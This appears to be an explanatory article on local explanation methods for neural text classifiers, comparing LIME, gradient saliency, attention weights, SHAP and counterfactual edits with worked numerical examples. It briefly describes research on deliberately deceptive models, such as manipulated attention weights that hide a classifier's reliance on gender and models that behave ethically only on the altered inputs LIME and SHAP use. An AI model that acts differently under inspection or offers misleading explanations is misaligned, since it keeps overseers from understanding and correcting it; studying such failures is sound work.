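# Cross-checking local explanations of neural text classifiers with several methods

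## What a local explanation claims and how four kinds differ

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text to one of a fixed set of categories, for example a film review to "positive" or "negative". Until the early 2010s, most classifiers used features that people had chosen, such as words, word counts and parts of speech. These features were interpretable by design, as Saha, Majumdar and Mitra (2022) note in *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods*. Neural classifiers learn their own internal features from examples. They are usually more accurate but much harder to interpret.

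A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one output for one input. It is narrower than a global explanation, which describes how a model behaves on all or most inputs. Several families of methods produce local explanations of text classifiers, and they often explain the same prediction differently.

### From words to a probability

A neural classifier first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. Training sets these numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a person could state.

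The next step depends on the classifier's design. The simplest classifier in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) uses embeddings of 128 numbers each. It computes a weighted sum of the token embeddings, and a final linear layer turns that sum into one score per category. The base version of BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification, has twelve layers before that last step. In each layer, every token's representation takes in information from the other tokens. The classifier then computes its scores from the representation of one special token at the start of the text.

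The score for a category is its logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. With two categories, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. A difference of 0 gives each category a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 2.3 gives the higher-scoring category about 0.91. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) uses an invented classifier that assigns this second probability to "positive" for the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy".

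A local explanation has to account for one number, and how important a word appears can depend on whether that number is a logit or a probability. Suppose that removing a word shrinks the gap between the two logits by one. If the gap was 5, the probability falls only from 0.993 to 0.982, but if the gap was 1, it falls from 0.73 to 0.50. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) explain the probability of a class in *Why Should I Trust You?*, while Sarpong and Commey (2026) define the output as a logit in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Two explanations can therefore disagree even when neither method has made a mistake.

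The person requesting an explanation must also choose which category to explain. Madsen and colleagues invent a classifier that gives the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" a probability of only 0.18 for "negative", the correct label. A person checking this error can ask why the probability of "positive" is so high or why that of "negative" is so low. The answers mirror each other when the outputs are probabilities for two categories, but may not with twenty, because the probability that one category loses can go to any of the others.

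### What the scores assert

The most common form of local explanation is a list of attribution scores. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines it as one real number per token, each an estimate of that token's importance to the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts flu, where "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it. A doctor can compare these three items with medical knowledge before acting on the prediction.

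Such a list covers only one case. A word can matter a great deal across a dataset but hardly at all in the sentence at hand, or the reverse. A list of single-word scores also tends to suggest that each word contributes separately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, identify this as an assumption behind heat maps, the coloured displays of such scores, but do not endorse it. The assumption fails in a fact-checking example from Sun, where a claim and a piece of evidence both contain the name "Rodney" and the correspondence between the two occurrences supports the verdict. A separate score for each occurrence cannot express that correspondence.

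### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge acts on reasons the model never used.

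They also describe a fictional system that separates the two properties completely. Its heat map over each text highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users trust the sensible-looking heat maps and distrust the odd ones, so they get better at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones. Yet every heat map is false, because the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. The system would still succeed in a study that measured only how well people performed.

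Researchers have found convincing explanations that misrepresent how a model made its prediction. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) describes a test for models that explain their predictions in free text. An editor alters an input until the prediction changes, and the test then checks whether the written explanation reflects the alteration. If it doesn't, the explanation has left out something that affected the prediction. Attention weights can also mislead. Pruthi and colleagues found that people who saw manipulated weights believed that a classifier ignored gender when it relied on it.

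An explanation can also be right even when it looks wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts. The explanation for one post gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. The training data supported the explanation, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is unrelated to the task. A reader who rejected the explanation as implausible would have dismissed evidence of this fault.

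Jacovi and Goldberg hold that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject classing explanations as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs. The field still has no settled way to measure this. Tests rely on proxies because the model's decision process cannot be observed directly, and Sun, writing in July 2026, calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

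### LIME, gradients, attention and edits

LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced, removes random words from a text many times, records the classifier's output for each shortened copy, and fits a simple linear model to the results. The coefficients of this surrogate model are the attribution scores, and a positive score means the output tends to be higher when the word is present. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, but many of the shortened copies are off-distribution text, unlike anything in the training data.

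Gradient saliency measures how fast the output changes when a token's embedding changes slightly. The simplest version gives only the size of that effect, so it cannot separate words that support a category from words that count against it, as Madsen and colleagues point out. Two variants, gradient × input and integrated gradients, also give the sign.

Attention weights come from inside the model. They are the shares the network gives to tokens when it averages information over a text, so they lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. Pruthi and colleagues warn that the network usually averages final-layer representations, which already contain information from neighbouring words, so a high weight on a position does not necessarily mean a high weight on the word there. BERT's base version has twelve sets of weights in each of its twelve layers, so someone also has to decide which of the 144 sets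 to show or how to combine them.

A counterfactual edit is a small, readable change to the text, made to see whether the output changes. For example, a person might replace "unfulfilling" with "fulfilling" in the phrase about the suspense drama and run the classifier again. The result shows the effect of the whole swap, but does not separate the effect of removing "unfulfilling" from that of adding "fulfilling".

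Comparisons also often include leave-one-out and SHAP. Leave-one-out removes each word in turn and records the change in the output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each word its average contribution over all possible combinations of the other words.

| Method | Question it answers | Access it needs | Cost for one text | Signed scores? |
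|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Which words go with a higher output across many randomly shortened copies? | Outputs only | One run per copy, often thousands | Yes |
| Gradient saliency | How sensitive is the output to a slight change in each embedding? | Gradients | One forward and one backward pass; many more for integrated gradients | In some versions |
| Attention weights | What share does each position get in the model's averaging? | Internal weights of a model with attention | One forward pass | No |
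| Counterfactual edit | Does the output change if the text reads differently here? | Outputs only | One run for the original and one per edit | No word scores, but the change in output has a direction |
| Leave-one-out | How much does the output change without this one word? | Outputs only | One run for the original and one per word | Yes |
| SHAP | What does this word add on average, over all combinations of the others? | Outputs only | Doubles with each added word if exact; less if approximate | Yes |

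The methods differ enough in computing time to affect which ones people use. Ribeiro and colleagues reported that LIME with 5,000 samples took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest, a model that is quick to run, and about ten minutes for a large image network. Integrated gradients requires less computation. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced it, recommends 20 to 300 gradient computations. Exact SHAP is impractical for most texts because twenty words already have more than a million combinations. The survey by Madsen and colleagues describes two ways to reduce this number, grouping words together and approximating.

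### Why a difference need not be an error, or a match a proof

A classifier might give a review a probability of 0.99 for "positive" if it contains "superb" or "moving" or both, and 0.05 if it contains neither. For a review that contains both, leave-one-out gives each word a score of zero, because the other word keeps the output at 0.99. LIME gives both words positive scores, because some of its shortened copies of the review lack both and the output drops there. Gradient saliency may be close to zero if the output has levelled off and slight changes no longer move it. A counterfactual edit flips the label only if it replaces both words. All of these results are correct, but the zeros from leave-one-out do not show that the classifier ignores the two words.

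Sarpong and Commey conclude from such cases that when two methods differ, asking which one is correct is "usually ill-posed", because each method builds in its own choices about what it means for a feature to be absent and what to compare the input with. These choices are easy to overlook in text. Leave-one-out compares a sentence with the same sentence minus a word. Integrated gradients compares the sentence with a baseline, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends setting every embedding in that baseline to zero, which corresponds to no valid text. The two comparisons need not give a word the same score.

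Two methods can disagree because they measure different things, but also because one of them measures its own quantity badly. If a classifier's output varies in a strongly non-linear way even for texts close to the original, no linear surrogate will fit it well, and LIME's coefficients will describe the classifier poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest estimating the fit and showing it to the user. For integrated gradients, one can check that the scores add up approximately to the difference between the output for the text and the output for the baseline. It makes sense to run such checks before interpreting a disagreement, since a badly fitted surrogate and a real difference in what the methods measure can look the same on a heat map.

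Agreement between two explanation methods is better evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. Madsen and colleagues list comparison with other methods among the common ways to evaluate an explanation, and suggest that a correlation between two different types of method can support both. LIME and SHAP would often fail for the same reason, since both feed altered texts to the classifier. Madsen and colleagues also report that someone can build a model that behaves ethically on altered inputs and unethically on real ones. LIME and SHAP could then agree closely on an explanation that makes the model look ethical, and both would be wrong about the text the classifier received. A gradient computed on the unaltered text does not share that weakness, so its agreement with LIME would be stronger evidence, although both could still miss an effect that depends on two words together.

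## A short review explained by LIME alone

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. It is "model-agnostic" because it needs only a classifier's outputs. In an early success, LIME showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on "Posting", "Host" and "Re". Ribeiro and colleagues also tested the classifier on 819 web pages about Christianity and 819 about atheism. Its accuracy fell from 94% on held-out posts to 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would give 50%. They then removed many of the misleading features from the training data and retrained the classifier. Its accuracy was lower on held-out posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the original classifier, which generalized less well.

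Ribeiro and colleagues recruited crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not experts in machine learning, and showed them explanations of six posts, with at most six words in each explanation. Using these explanations, the workers were good at picking the classifier that would do better on the web pages. Other workers marked words that the classifier should not use. After three rounds of marking and retraining, each taking under four minutes, the classifiers did much better on the web pages.

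The fault also appeared in a random forest, not only in support vector machines. The project page *LIME* describes a forest of 500 trees that reached 92.4% accuracy on the same two newsgroups, and "Posting" again appeared in the forest's explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues also tested LIME on models whose important words they knew. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words of any product review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. A simpler method, which removed the most influential words one by one until the prediction changed, did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often had no effect.

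Both tests show that LIME can find the words that matter. They provide less evidence about whether its coefficients correctly describe a word's effect when that effect depends on neighbouring words. "Posting" pointed towards atheism in nearly every post that contained it. The effect of "bad" is less consistent, since the word counts against a film on its own but in the film's favour in "not bad".

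### From a text to a list of coefficients

Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) describe how the standard software works in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. LIME first lists the distinct words in the text. For example, "not bad, not bad at all" has six words but four distinct ones. For each sample, LIME draws a number uniformly from 1 to the number of distinct words, then deletes that many distinct words at random, removing every occurrence of each. In "the acting is not good but the plot is not dull", a sample that loses "not" loses it in both places, so the coefficient for "not" combines two effects that probably have opposite signs.

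LIME repeats this 5,000 times by default and runs the classifier on every shortened copy. The average copy has lost slightly more than half of its distinct words, so LIME gives each copy a weight that falls as more words go missing. It represents each copy as a row of ones and zeros, one for each word kept and zero for each word deleted, and measures the cosine distance between that row and the row of ones that stands for the full text. If s of the d distinct words are missing, the weight is

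π = exp( −(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν² )

where ν is the bandwidth, which controls how quickly the weight falls. At the default of 0.25, a copy that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. The weight depends only on how many words are missing. Losing "the" counts as moving just as far from the original as losing "not".

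The last step is a weighted ridge regression, which fits a linear model while discouraging large coefficients. It chooses an intercept and one coefficient per word to minimise

Σ πᵢ (yᵢ − β·zᵢ)² + λ‖β‖²

yᵢ is the classifier's output for copy i, zᵢ is its row of ones and zeros (with an extra 1 for the intercept), and β holds the intercept and the coefficients. The penalty λ is 1 by default. Mardaoui and Garreau point out that the penalty hardly matters with 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, because the sum of errors is far larger. The user usually sees only the few largest coefficients.

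### Two correct numbers for "bad"

An invented classifier gives the review "not bad" a probability of 0.9 for "positive". It gives "bad" alone 0.1, "not" alone 0.4, and an empty text 0.5. Keeping or removing each word can produce only these four texts, so random sampling is unnecessary. An ordinary linear regression, with all four texts weighted equally and no penalty, produces an intercept of 0.275, a coefficient of +0.35 for "not" and a coefficient of +0.05 for "bad".

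| Text | Classifier's output | Linear model's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.900 | 0.675 | +0.225 |
| "bad" | 0.100 | 0.325 | −0.225 |
| "not" | 0.400 | 0.625 | −0.225 |
| (empty) | 0.500 | 0.275 | +0.225 |

Deleting "bad" from the review lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.4. This drop of 0.5 is ten times the word's LIME coefficient, which on its own suggests that "bad" hardly matters.

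Both numbers are correct. Adding "bad" raises the output by 0.5 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is missing. The coefficient of +0.05 averages these two effects over all shortened versions of the review. Deleting "bad" from the full text measures its effect in the review as written, which is usually what a person wants to know when asking why this review scored 0.9. Likewise, the coefficient of +0.35 for "not" averages a rise of 0.8 and a fall of 0.1.

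The linear model fits poorly, which is a warning about its explanation. It accounts for about 38% of the variation in the classifier's four outputs (R² = 0.38) and misses each by 0.225, because the effect of each word depends on whether the other is present. The empty text gets an output of 0.5. "Not" alone lowers that by 0.1 and "bad" alone lowers it by 0.4, so a purely additive classifier would give "not bad" an output of 0, but this one gives it 0.9. Two single-word coefficients can't capture that difference, though adding a third for "both words present" would make the fit exact.

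A good fit can also be misleading if the samples leave out the text being explained. In the sampling that Mardaoui and Garreau describe, every sample is missing at least one word, so the full review is never sampled. For "not bad", this leaves three texts and three numbers to fit (the intercept and two coefficients), and with enough samples and no penalty the fit is perfect. The coefficients are −0.1 for "not" and −0.4 for "bad", and R² is 1, but the surrogate predicts 0 for the full review. Few real texts are this short, but comparing the surrogate's prediction for the original text with the classifier's output is a useful check in addition to R².

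### What the coefficients approach as samples accumulate

Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's coefficients settle around fixed values as the number of samples grows, and worked out what those values are. The analysis sets the ridge penalty to zero and leaves out any preselection of words. For a word j, the limit is

βⱼ = (1/c) { σ₁ E[π f] + σ₂ E[π zⱼ f] + σ₃ Σ E[π zₖ f] }

where the sum runs over all words k other than j. E stands for the average over LIME's random copies, f is the classifier's output for a copy, π is the copy's weight, and zⱼ is 1 if the copy has kept word j and 0 otherwise. The constants c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. The classifier therefore enters the formula only through its weighted average output over all copies and over the copies that keep each word.

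The formula is easier to read when the bandwidth is very large, so that all copies have nearly equal weight. Up to a constant factor, and an error that shrinks as the text gets longer, it becomes

βⱼ ≈ E[f | word j kept] − (1/d) Σ E[f | word k kept]

LIME averages the output over the copies that keep word j, then subtracts the typical average for the other words. The subtraction is needed because a copy that keeps one word has usually kept many others. In a long text, LIME's sampling keeps any given word about half the time, but about two thirds of the time among copies that keep another given word. Without the subtraction, every word of a favourable review would get credit for the favourable words that tended to be kept with it.

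The formula is also linear in the classifier. If a classifier's output is the sum of two simpler models' outputs, each of its LIME coefficients is the sum of the two models' coefficients, apart from sampling noise. A random forest averages the outputs of many trees, so its explanation is the average of the trees' explanations.

Mardaoui and Garreau considered classifiers that represent a text by TF-IDF values, which are high for words that are frequent in the text and rare in the whole collection. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a learned weight and adds up the results. In the limit, LIME's coefficient for a word is approximately 1.36 times the product for that word, so the ranking of the words is right even though the coefficients are too large. The derivation assumes a very large bandwidth, but 100 runs at the default settings on a text with 29 distinct words matched it well.

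LIME also explains simple decision trees well. If a tree outputs 1 whenever a particular word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME gives that word a coefficient of 1 and every other word 0. Mardaoui and Garreau also tried a tree that outputs 1 if a restaurant review contains "food", or if it contains both "about" and "everything". LIME gave all three words high coefficients, with "food" the highest, and gave the remaining words coefficients near zero.

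The size of a coefficient needs more careful interpretation when a rule requires several words together. For a long text and a large bandwidth, their formula gives each of two jointly required words a coefficient about 0.5 higher than that of an unrelated word. With three required words, the difference is about 0.3. Yet deleting any one required word from the full text would lower the output from 1 to 0. LIME identifies the right words here, but its coefficients understate the effect of each deletion because many of the copies were already missing another required word, so their output was already 0.

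These guarantees cover linear models and simple trees, but not neural classifiers. Researchers have since derived a similar formula for a one-layer classifier with attention.

### How much the answer changes between runs

LIME's results also depend on which words it randomly deletes. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) argues that LIME remains popular, despite well-documented instability across repeated runs, because it is general and faster than exact SHAP. The survey *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) lists four known problems: instability, samples that are not local enough, surrogates that fit badly, and computing time. Reducing one problem can worsen another. For example, using more samples makes the results more stable but takes longer.

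Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, measured how sample size affects LIME's explanations of text classifiers. They explained the predictions of three neural classifiers, including BERT, using 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from the default 5,000. Average similarity was 82% and 84% on two collections of shorter texts and 71.5% on film reviews from IMDb. On the film reviews, when there were fewer than about 4,000 samples, small changes in the number produced clearly different explanations. Further increases mattered less and less. Earlier work that used only 500 samples had therefore made LIME look less stable than it is at its default. Changing the sample size also changes the random draw, so these figures combine both effects.

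Changing only LIME's random seed can leave its average score almost unchanged. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) ran LIME with 30 seeds on 50 sentences from film reviews and scored how well its rankings matched words that people had marked as important. The mean score was 0.510, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.003. But in an average, a word that moves up in one explanation can offset a word that moves down in another, so this stability offers little reassurance to someone looking at a single explanation.

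Tan, Tian and Li (2023), in *GLIME*, traced instability in LIME's image explanations to the sample weights. Even with 16,384 samples, explanations of the same image from two random seeds overlapped by less than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the default image settings, almost every sample had a weight so close to zero that the penalty on large coefficients dominated the fit. For an image divided into 20 regions, a sample with half of them removed had a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. They propose drawing samples close to the original instead of sampling everywhere and then discounting most of them.

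That diagnosis probably explains little of the instability in text, where a sample that has lost half its words still has a weight of 0.50. Burger and colleagues left the cause open. The number of words is a more likely cause, because LIME has to estimate many more coefficients from 5,000 samples for a long review than for a short one. Mardaoui and Garreau's theorem is consistent with this, but the sample size it guarantees to be sufficient grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, which is far too conservative for choosing a sample size. A practical alternative is to repeat the explanation with several seeds and increase the sample size until the leading words stop changing.

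LIME can require a lot of computing on long documents. In *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier*, Dhaubhadel, Mohd-Yusof and colleagues (2025) studied a classifier of cancer pathology reports. They had used LIME in earlier work and found that getting stable results on such long texts took a great deal of computing. For the new study, which needed explanations of thousands of reports, they used gradient × input.

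LIME's coefficients also depend on the bandwidth, and drawing more samples does not remove this effect. Mardaoui and Garreau varied it for one text and found that the coefficient of the word "came" was negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the value. If the sign of a word's coefficient depends on the bandwidth, the word should not count as evidence for or against the prediction, even if its coefficient is stable across random seeds.

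Small changes to the text can also alter an explanation. Burger and colleagues built a program that replaces less important words with near-synonyms without changing the predicted category. In one description of symptoms, it changed "gets" to "becomes" and "regularly" to "consistently". The classifier still predicted peptic ulcers, but "joint", in "joint pain", fell from third place in LIME's ranking to eleventh. This is not necessarily LIME's error, because removing a word can affect the classifier's output differently in two texts that it puts in the same category. One would have to delete "joint" from both versions to find out whether the classifier's behaviour had changed or only LIME's estimate of it.

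### Broken text and fluent replacements

Drawing more samples does not help if the samples are unlike the text the classifier was trained on. Mihaila and colleagues give the example of "The movie was bad", which LIME may shorten to "movie bad". A neural classifier may give erratic outputs on such text, and LIME then fits its surrogate to those outputs. The objection is strongest when the task concerns the form of the sentence. For example, a classifier that judges grammaticality may reject nearly every shortened copy, whichever word is missing.

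The fragments show how the classifier behaves on incomplete text, which is sometimes useful. A header word like "Posting" has much the same effect with or without a complete sentence around it. But in the "not bad" example, the output for "not" alone affects both coefficients, and it is hard to say what the classifier should output for the one-word review "not".

In 2025 and 2026, two groups proposed using a language model to write fluent samples. In *LLiMe*, Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues (2025) use the classifier's responses to guide a language model as it writes variants of the text. Their method also returns a counterfactual and the set of edits that most influence the classifier's decision. They report that its explanations are richer and easier to interpret than those of standard LIME.

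Mihaila and colleagues object that free paraphrase changes too much at once. If a variant has new vocabulary, a new word order and a new tone, a linear model cannot separate the effects of these changes on the output. Their method, LIME-LLM, keeps LIME's rows of ones and zeros but changes what a zero means. The language model must leave every word marked 1 unchanged and write something new in each place marked 0. It produces one text for each row, so every change in the text corresponds to a zero in the row.

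The language model fills the gaps in half of the samples with words that should preserve the classifier's original category, and in the other half with words that should push the text into a different one. For the second half, the instructions forbid synonyms of important words, because language models tend to replace "terrible" with "poor" when the aim is to reverse the judgement. LIME-LLM needs only 20 samples per explanation, which the language model writes in a single call. LIME-LLM then weights the samples by a mixture of shared words and similarity of meaning, and fits a linear surrogate as LIME does.

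Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on BERT classifiers with 150 short texts, 50 each from collections of film-review sentences, hateful or offensive posts, and ungrammatical sentences. They used only texts that the classifiers had labelled correctly. Human annotators had marked the words that justified each label. The score was the ROC-AUC, which is roughly the chance that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5.

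| Method | Film reviews | Hateful or offensive posts | Ungrammatical sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM came first in all three columns, ahead even of integrated gradients, which has access to the classifier's internals. On a second measure, which depends more on whether the highest-ranked words are the marked ones, integrated gradients scored higher than LIME-LLM on the film reviews (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly higher on the hateful posts (0.491 against 0.485).

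These scores compare explanations with human judgement, so they measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, although Mihaila and colleagues describe them as evidence of fidelity. Annotators would be unlikely to have marked "Posting" for the newsgroup classifier, so LIME would have scored worse for identifying what the classifier relied on.

LIME's lowest scores are also hard to explain by broken text alone. If the fragments carried no information, LIME's rankings would be random and score about 0.5. A score of 0.255 means that unmarked words ranked above marked ones about three-quarters of the time, which suggests a systematic cause, perhaps in how the comparison treated positive and negative coefficients. The figures for LLiMe come from a rival team's run of the method. LLiMe failed to produce a valid explanation for 86% of the hateful posts, probably because safety filters stopped the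 language model from paraphrasing them.

Fluent replacement makes the explanation depend on the model that writes the samples. In "not bad", a language model might replace "bad" with "terrible" or "good". If the classifier gave "not terrible" 0.85 and "not good" 0.1, "bad" would look unimportant with the first replacement and decisive with the second. LIME's deletions are crude, but they do not depend on a second model.

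Mihaila and colleagues measured part of this dependence. Their main results used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write the samples. With GPT-4.1, the score on film reviews fell from 0.681 to 0.578, which removed more than half of the gain over LIME. With Gemini 3 Flash, that score was almost unchanged at 0.682, but the score on ungrammatical sentences fell from 0.598 to 0.544. Most of these scores were still well above LIME's, but changing the model that wrote the samples often made as much difference as choosing between LIME-LLM and integrated gradients.

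The writing model can also influence which words the method examines. LIME-LLM tends to replace words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. It also estimates a coefficient for every word from only 20 samples, so a sentence with 20 distinct words has as many coefficients as samples, before counting the intercept. If a classifier relied on a word that no reader would think relevant, the samples might rarely replace it. Mihaila and colleagues did not test classifiers with a known shortcut of that kind, so their results don't show whether LIME-LLM would have found "Posting".

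## A one-layer classifier where attention, gradients and LIME have formulas

Mardaoui and Garreau derived formulas for LIME's coefficients on linear models and simple decision trees. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) derives them for a small neural classifier with attention, along with the classifier's gradient. The attention weights, gradient scores and LIME coefficients for one prediction are then all formulas in the same few quantities, and comparing these formulas shows which term makes two methods differ.

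The classifier labels film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative. It has one attention layer and a final linear layer, with no further non-linear step between them. Every input has 256 positions. If a review is shorter, the same token that stands for unknown words fills the rest.

### Query, key and value

The classifier adds a vector that encodes each token's position in the text to that token's embedding. The sum for the token at position t, eₜ, has 128 numbers. Three learned matrices, K, V and Q, turn these sums into vectors of 64 numbers. The key, kₜ = K eₜ, affects how much attention the token gets, and the value, vₜ = V eₜ, is what the token adds to the average. The classifier compares the query, q = Q e, with every key. Each token has a query, but this classifier uses only the query of a special token at the start of the text, so e is that token's sum.

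The comparison produces an attention logit for each position:

sₜ = q·kₜ / 8

The dot product q·kₜ is large when the key points in the same direction as the query, and 8 is the square root of the key's length. A softmax then turns the attention logits into attention weights:

αₜ = exp(sₜ) / Σ exp(sᵤ)

The classifier averages the values using these weights, and the final layer, L, turns the average into a single number. Both steps are linear, so applying L to each value first gives the same result. This produces one number per token, wₜ = L vₜ, which is how far the token's value pushes the output up or down. The score is the weighted average of the pushes:

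f = Σ αₜ wₜ

The classifier labels a review positive if f is above zero. The keys determine αₜ and the values determine wₜ. Because the keys and values come from different matrices, a token can have a high attention weight and a push of zero.

This calculation describes one head. The full classifier runs several heads side by side, each with its own matrices, and averages their scores.

### Attention scores have no sign

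In a one-head classifier, the attention weight αₜ is exactly how much the score would rise if token t's push rose by 1 and all the attention weights stayed the same. The weight does not depend on whether the actual push is positive, negative or zero.

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2025), in slides also titled *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, show the weights for the sentence "AI in Paris is great but the weather is bad". "Great" gets 0.16 and "bad" 0.17, although the words point to opposite verdicts. "AI" gets the highest weight, 0.19.

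With several heads, each token also has several weights to merge into one. Lopardo and colleagues consider the two most common ways, taking the average or the maximum over the heads. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose one token gets a weight of 0.5 in one of six heads and zero in the rest, while another gets 0.15 in all six. The first token has the higher maximum (0.5 against 0.15), but the second has the higher average (0.15 against 0.08).

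Neither the average nor the maximum attention weight across heads shows when heads cancel out. If a token has a weight of 0.5 in both heads of a two-head classifier, with a push of +2 in one and −2 in the other, its average and maximum weights are both 0.5, but it adds nothing to the score.

Lopardo and colleagues compared seven scores on the sentence "attention based explanations are popular but questionable": the average and maximum attention weights, LIME, and four gradient-based scores. All seven marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Only the two attention scores ranked "popular" first. LIME's result is some evidence against that ranking, because LIME runs the classifier on copies of the sentence that lack "popular". Deleting only that word would be a more direct test.

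### What the gradient measures

The gradient of the score with respect to a token is a list of 128 rates of change, one for each coordinate of eₜ. There are several ways to reduce the list to a single number:

| Score | Calculation | Result for gradient (3, −4) and embedding (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Average of the gradient's coordinates | −0.5 |
| L1 norm | Sum of their absolute values | 7 |
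| L2 norm | Square root of the sum of their squares | 5 |
| Gradient × input | Dot product of gradient and embedding | 2 |

The L1 and L2 norms have no sign. The mean can be negative, but its sign means little because the sign of each embedding coordinate is arbitrary. If we reversed the sign of the second coordinate in every embedding and adjusted the matrices to match, the classifier's output would stay the same for every text. The gradient in the table would become (3, 4) and its mean would become 3.5, but gradient × input would still be 2 because the embedding would become (2, −1).

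For one head, the gradient that Lopardo and colleagues derived is

∇f = αₜ VᵀLᵀ + (αₜ / 8) (wₜ − f) Kᵀq

The first term is the effect through the token's value. A small change in the embedding alters the token's push, which changes the score in proportion to the attention weight. The second term is the effect through attention. The same change alters the token's key, which shifts attention between that token and the others. Gaining attention raises the score if the token's push is above the average push, f, and lowers it if the push is below. With several heads, the gradient is the average of this expression over the heads.

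Both terms contain αₜ, so a token with almost no attention has almost no gradient. Lopardo and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why gradient scores correlate with attention weights. In a one-head classifier, VᵀLᵀ is the same vector for every token, so if the second term is small, the L1 and L2 norms are the attention weights multiplied by a constant. The two methods would then agree perfectly, but their agreement would not be evidence that either is right.

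Gradient × input avoids this problem because it also depends on the token's own embedding. Multiplying the gradient by eₜ turns the first vector into the token's push and the second into its attention logit:

gradient × input = αₜ [ wₜ + sₜ (wₜ − f) ]

### LIME's coefficients for the same classifier

LIME's deletions replace a word with the placeholder token, so each shortened copy keeps its length. Lopardo and colleagues inserted the classifier into the limit formula for LIME's coefficients and simplified the result. For one head and a word at position t, the coefficient is approximately

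βₜ ≈ (3/2) (αₜ wₜ − αₕ wₕ)

αₜ wₜ is the word's attention weight multiplied by its push, and αₕ wₕ is the same product for the placeholder at that position. LIME measures how much more the word contributes than the placeholder would. If the two products are equal, the coefficient is close to zero. If both pushes are zero, the coefficient is zero however much attention the word gets. Lopardo and colleagues regard this as an advantage over attention weights, because the final layer has cancelled the word's influence.

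The approximation holds for long reviews in a much longer input window, where each word has such a small share of the attention that replacing one barely changes the shares of the others. The proof also assumes that no word occurs twice. Lopardo and colleagues tested the formula on ordinary reviews with repeated words and considered its match with the LIME software very good. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of coefficients averaged 0.808, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.1 per word for a review with 71 distinct words.

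The factor of 3/2 appears to be too large. If the placeholder always gets the same attention as the word it replaces, the score is an exact sum of one term per word, and unpenalized linear regression recovers those terms with a factor of 1. The proof appears to assume that every number of deletions is equally likely among copies that keep a given word. These copies tend to have fewer deletions, and correcting for this also gives a factor of 1. The signs and ranking of the words are the same with either factor.

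### Three tokens by hand

An invented one-head classifier shows how much the formulas' results can differ. Its input has three tokens with attention logits of ln 6, ln 3 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The tokens' pushes are 0, +2 and −3, so the score is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.3. In the LIME row, the placeholder contributes nothing to the score.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
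|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push | 0 | +2 | −3 |
| LIME formula | 0 | 0.90 | −0.45 |
| Gradient × input | −0.32 | 1.16 | −0.30 |
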